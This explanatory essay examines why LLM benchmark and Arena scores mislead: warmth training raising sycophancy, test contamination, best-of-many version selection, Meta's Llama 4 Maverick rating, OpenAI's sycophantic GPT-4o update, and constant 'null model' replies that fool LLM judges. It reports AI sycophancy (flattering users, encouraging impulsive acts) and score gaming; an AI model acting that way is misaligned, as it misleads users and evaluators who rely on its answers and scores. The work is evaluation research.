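In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that a friendlier tone also affected accuracy, although it looks like a change in P alone. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and asked the models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

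On plain questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer. Agreeing with users when they are wrong is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

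The warm models kept their scores on MMLU and GSM8K, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. So most of them still had the knowledge to answer exam questions, but they used it less well in conversation. A developer who checked only these two benchmarks would have missed this problem in most of the models.

To check that warmth was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. The researchers had people confirm that the warm answers seemed warmer but didn't test whether people preferred them overall, so the study shows that training for warmth can increase errors but not that it raises ratings.

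*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training data caused the decline in scores. The researchers fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with the replies either unaltered or made warmer. On three question sets that both studies drew on, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, the models' scores fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the unaltered replies and 5.9 after training on the warmer ones.

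This is hard to reconcile with the results for the cold versions, whose scores barely fell. Fine-tuning of any kind may harm small models more, and Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations. The unaltered replies also came from older versions of ChatGPT, whereas GPT-4o had rewritten the cold ones, so the two controls differ in more than tone. Shi and colleagues gave two of the three question sets as multiple choice, a format in which most of the warm models in the earlier study had kept their scores.

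Another of their results supports part of the original claim. They built a smaller training set that matched the tests better, and warm training on it changed scores on the same three question sets by no more than three points. But scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. The smallest drop could be chance on 125 questions, and there was no version with an unaltered tone for comparison. Still, warmth seems to affect what a model is willing to say more than what it can recall.

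Current models still show this tension. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 500 conversations. They were often sycophantic but seldom cold. When instructed to put accuracy first, all eight became less sycophantic, but seven more often failed to acknowledge feelings that deserved it. An instruction can therefore change the balance between sycophancy and coldness, but this one didn't remove the trade-off.

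### When test scores rise and ratings don't

The formula also implies that a gain in K adds nothing to a rating if voters never need it. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 prompts are competition mathematics problems, and training raises a model's success rate on them from 20% to 70%. The model now gets 15 more answers right. Even if each turned a loss into a win, its overall win rate would rise only from 50% to 51.5%, or about 10 points on Arena's scale. In *RSI Arena*, the model with by far the best mathematics score came eighth of ten in the voting, though limits on answer length also contributed.

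People may also fail to notice that a model has improved at a skill they need. Wen and colleagues trained another set of models with a reward for correctness, which they checked against the answer key or the full set of programming tests. Accuracy went up on both tasks, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, the training had not rewarded the model for explaining its answers, so its arguments were unconvincing. People could not easily tell its correct answers from guesses, and often answered that they were unsure.

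An LLM judge can miss an improvement even when it is able to check the answers. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, using the prompt from the LIMA study.

| Test | Accuracy, general training | Accuracy, training on the task | Judge prefers general | Judge prefers task |
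|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions combining several facts | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On at least 32% of the mathematics problems, only the second copy was right, yet it won almost none of the comparisons. Even if every "neither" verdict fell on those problems, the judge must have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the test. GPT-4o could have solved these school exercises, so it seems to have rewarded the first copy's chatty style without checking the answers. In the formula, its weight on knowledge, w, was close to zero for mathematics. On the questions that combined several facts, the same judge with the same prompt favoured the more accurate copy, so a judge's weight on knowledge can differ greatly between kinds of question.

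## What happens when developers aim at the score?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers have good reason to target benchmark scores, since scores influence funding and which models people use. An objective test loses the most value when a model has memorised its answers. Arena is harder to prepare for because visitors ask new questions, but a developer can tune a model to voters' tastes, or test many versions and publish only the highest score, which is partly due to luck.

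### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on text from the web and people post test questions there.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination in four public base models. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Base models often continue with made-up questions, but some of these models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced four more problems from HumanEval, a programming test, in their original order and with a spelling mistake intact.

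A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the stored answer. ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

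The recalculation overstates how much ERNIE gained from contamination, because it gives no credit for leaked questions the model could have solved anyway. The published figures also show how well ERNIE did on the questions it didn't recite.

| Benchmark | Questions leaked | Original score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% |
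| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86% |

On GSM8K, ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked questions right and 86% of the others. It may be able to solve most of these problems without relying on memory, or it may have memorised many of the others too without reciting them. Only a test on questions the model can't have seen would settle this.

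### Fresh and altered questions

Writing a new version of an old test can reveal contamination. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K with a new set of problems called GSM1k. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, while the best models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that contamination was part of the cause. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems.

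Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE, and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The scores may have dropped because the altered tasks are harder. Testing a model that had never seen the originals would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty, but the comparison didn't include one.

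*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) offers somewhat better evidence, because it also measured how often the test questions appear online. Rewording the questions lowered the accuracy of the six models it tested, and the drop was largest in the subjects with the most exposed questions. Extra difficulty alone wouldn't produce that pattern unless those subjects were also more sensitive to wording.

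Testers can also question a model to find out whether it has memorized a benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of a benchmark made of 500 real software problems. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each model reproduced either the reference solution or exact details of the task, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification number.

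This shows that all three models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points they gained from having seen them. Faults in the benchmark probably increased the advantage. Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function or parameter that the problem never mentioned. A correct solution without it could fail, but a model that had memorized the original fix could include it. GPT-5.2's reasoning on one problem mentioned such a parameter.

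OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which showed fewer signs of contamination. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

Models may also know rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. In one task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, models must write four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions don't mention vocal ranges, but the hidden tests check them. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges. It could have guessed them, since they are standard in music teaching. But an LLM judge found possible hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Better guessing could explain some of that increase, but probably not all of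 it.

### Practising the type of question

A developer can raise a test score without using any of the test's questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. Examples include adding multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choosing the data that give the best benchmark scores. They don't regard this as cheating but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

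They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. To compare the groups at equal computing power, they fitted the formula

accuracy = guessing score + a × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

where C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number θ is therefore the newer models' lead after allowing for computing power. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

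Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the improvement came from the older models, which suggests that the newer ones had already trained on similar data.

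Contamination is a less likely explanation because the lead depended on the format. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear lead when the researchers scored the probability of each answer's text. The newer models did much better when the same questions came with lettered options, as in MMLU. If they had memorised the answers, they should have had some advantage in both formats.

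For MMLU, this is good evidence that much of the apparent progress came from practice with multiple-choice questions. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because a model can learn mathematics as well as the test's format from 600,000 worked examples. If newer models had already learned that mathematics, their higher scores reflected a useful skill, even if older models could catch up.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) used a method that needs almost no practice data. They trained each model on one solved example, then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding it for giving the answer it reached most often. Before this training, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning led their base model by an average of 27%. Afterwards, the lead almost disappeared, though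 one model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed ahead.

Models did almost as well on questions that Wang and Heckel had held back, which suggests that training on the test's questions did little to inflate the results. The results also suggest that much of the fine-tuning brought out abilities the base model already had, which fits the earlier evidence about post-training. The fine-tuning could still help users, because the base model does worse on the same questions without it.

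Training can also be so narrow that a model learns little beyond the test. For example, models learned to follow IFEval's 25 types of constraint but did poorly on new types. New questions in the same format will reveal contamination but not narrow training, so testers also need to vary the type of question.

### The best of 27

Developers who want a high Arena rating can privately test several versions of a model, publish only the best, and withhold the results for the others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

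Choosing the version with the highest rating inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating includes some luck. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, any one of them has a 2.5% chance of being at least about 20 points too high. The chance that none of the 27 is that inflated is 0.975²⁷, or about 50%. So about half the time, the highest rating will be at least 20 points too high. The average inflation is also about 20 points.

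The size of the effect depends on the number of versions and the number of votes. When models are evenly matched, the standard error of a version's rating is roughly 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes on that version.

| Equally good versions tested | Average inflation with 1,200 votes each | Average inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
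| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

The researchers tested this on the real platform by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the difference was due to chance, as Arena pointed out. But a developer who published only the higher rating would still have benefited.

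In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena, then called LMArena, disputed the size of the effect. The study's text gives simulated gains of about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 for 20. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Arena's estimate is more realistic for that many votes, but an 11-point gain can still move a model up several places when ratings are close.

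The inflation also fades as new votes arrive. If a version starts with 1,200 votes and a rating 20 points too high, 2,000 new votes will reduce the error to about 7.5 points. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

Fresh votes don't remove real differences between versions. In a second experiment, two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, a gap less likely to be due to chance. LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is a proper use of a benchmark. That is reasonable if the model Arena's voters like best is also best for other users, but repeated testing can also select models that suit tastes specific to Arena.

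The two sides also disagreed about fairness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* described an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. Both sides had something at stake, because Cohere, whose researchers led the study, competes on the leaderboard and Arena runs it.

Private testing also gives developers more of Arena's prompts to train on. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raising the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70% lifted a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. Arena objected that an LLM judge scores Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't show that human ratings would rise as much. The objection is correct, but the experiment still shows how much training on prompts from one source can raise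 a model's score on other prompts from that source.

The best-of-many problem affects objective tests too, though usually less. Versions of a model answer the same fixed questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so an extra version adds less chance of a lucky high score than an unrelated model would. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the related versions are. On an older leaderboard of objective tests, they found that 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be convincing, even without any hidden versions.

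### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave an Arena rating of 1417. The rating was for an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download. The experimental version ranked second on Arena, or fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd.

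Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In them, the model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat.

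Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained the models on test sets, and blamed uneven quality on early problems with the services running them. Yann LeCun, who was leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This supports the complaint about the Arena rating but doesn't show that Meta trained on test sets.

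The experimental version's rating may have fairly measured how much Arena's voters liked it. The rating misled people because they could easily mistake it for the rating of the model they could download. Style control didn't solve this problem, since it moved the experimental version down only three places.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

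OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI didn't report testing each change separately after the failure, so we can't tell from its account how much the feedback contributed.

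Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated tests of subjects such as mathematics, programming and chat generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

The checks missed the problem because none that could block a release measured sycophancy. The user trial couldn't make up for this because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. If people tend to like flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the trial. Wen and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness, since training made wrong answers more convincing to the people who checked them.

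OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that behavioural problems could block a model's release even when user trials went well.

### High scores for answers with no content

An LLM judge gives developers a target they can test against as often as they like, without waiting for voters. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that even a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt, can get high scores from such judges: 86.5% on AlpacaEval after adjusting for length, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

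A person reading a few of these replies would reject them, and a model that always chose the same letter on MMLU would score no better than guessing. The result therefore shows a weakness in the judges that earlier tests of position and length bias could not measure. It doesn't show that developers used such tricks on real leaderboards, and the researchers describe their experiments as mainly a proof of concept.

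It is unclear how well later benchmarks resist this kind of attack. The best judges of 2026 do very well on JudgeBench, but its wrong answers are ordinary mistakes, not text written to fool a judge. A benchmark could easily reject a model that repeats one reply, but the researchers warn that a cheater could use a language model to write replies that are harder to notice. A convincing test would be to attack the current judge and prompt directly, then have people read a sample of the highest-scoring answers.

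### Is a gap between the two kinds of score a warning sign?

A large gap between a model's results on tests and in votes is a reason to look more closely. The model may have memorised the tests if it does much better on them, or its developer may have tuned it to please voters if it does much better in votes. But a large gap can also have many innocent causes.

Maverick shows both the value and the limits of this check. The experimental version ranked second in Arena's votes, while Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* put the released version 15th of 101 models on a combined score from many tests. That difference could have led someone to ask whether both rankings covered the same model. But the released version ranked 32nd in votes, lower than on the tests, and there is no good evidence that Meta had trained it on test questions. The two rankings also aren't directly comparable because they cover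 different sets of models.

Other gaps come from how people run the tests. In *RSI Arena*, a limit on answer length probably lowered one model's rating, and missing answer lines ruined another's test score.

A large gap between the two kinds of score is, by itself, weak evidence that developers tuned a model to one of them. Suppose developers have tuned 10 of 100 models this way, and 6 of those 10 have a large gap, as do 18 of the other 90 for other reasons. Only 6 of the 24 models with a large gap, or 25%, were tuned. The gap therefore raises the probability of tuning from 10% to 25%, which is enough to justify checking the model but not accusing its developers.

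Objective and subjective scores can agree even when a model has problems. The GPT-4o update did well in both automated tests and user trials, so comparing the two would not have revealed its problems. Scores may also agree because the developer aimed at both.

Comparing two scores of the same kind is usually more informative. A model should score about as well on new problems as on equally difficult GSM8K problems, whatever voters think of its style, so a much lower score on the new problems is good evidence of contamination or narrow practice. The equivalent check for votes is to collect new ratings for the exact version released to the public, as Arena did with Maverick.
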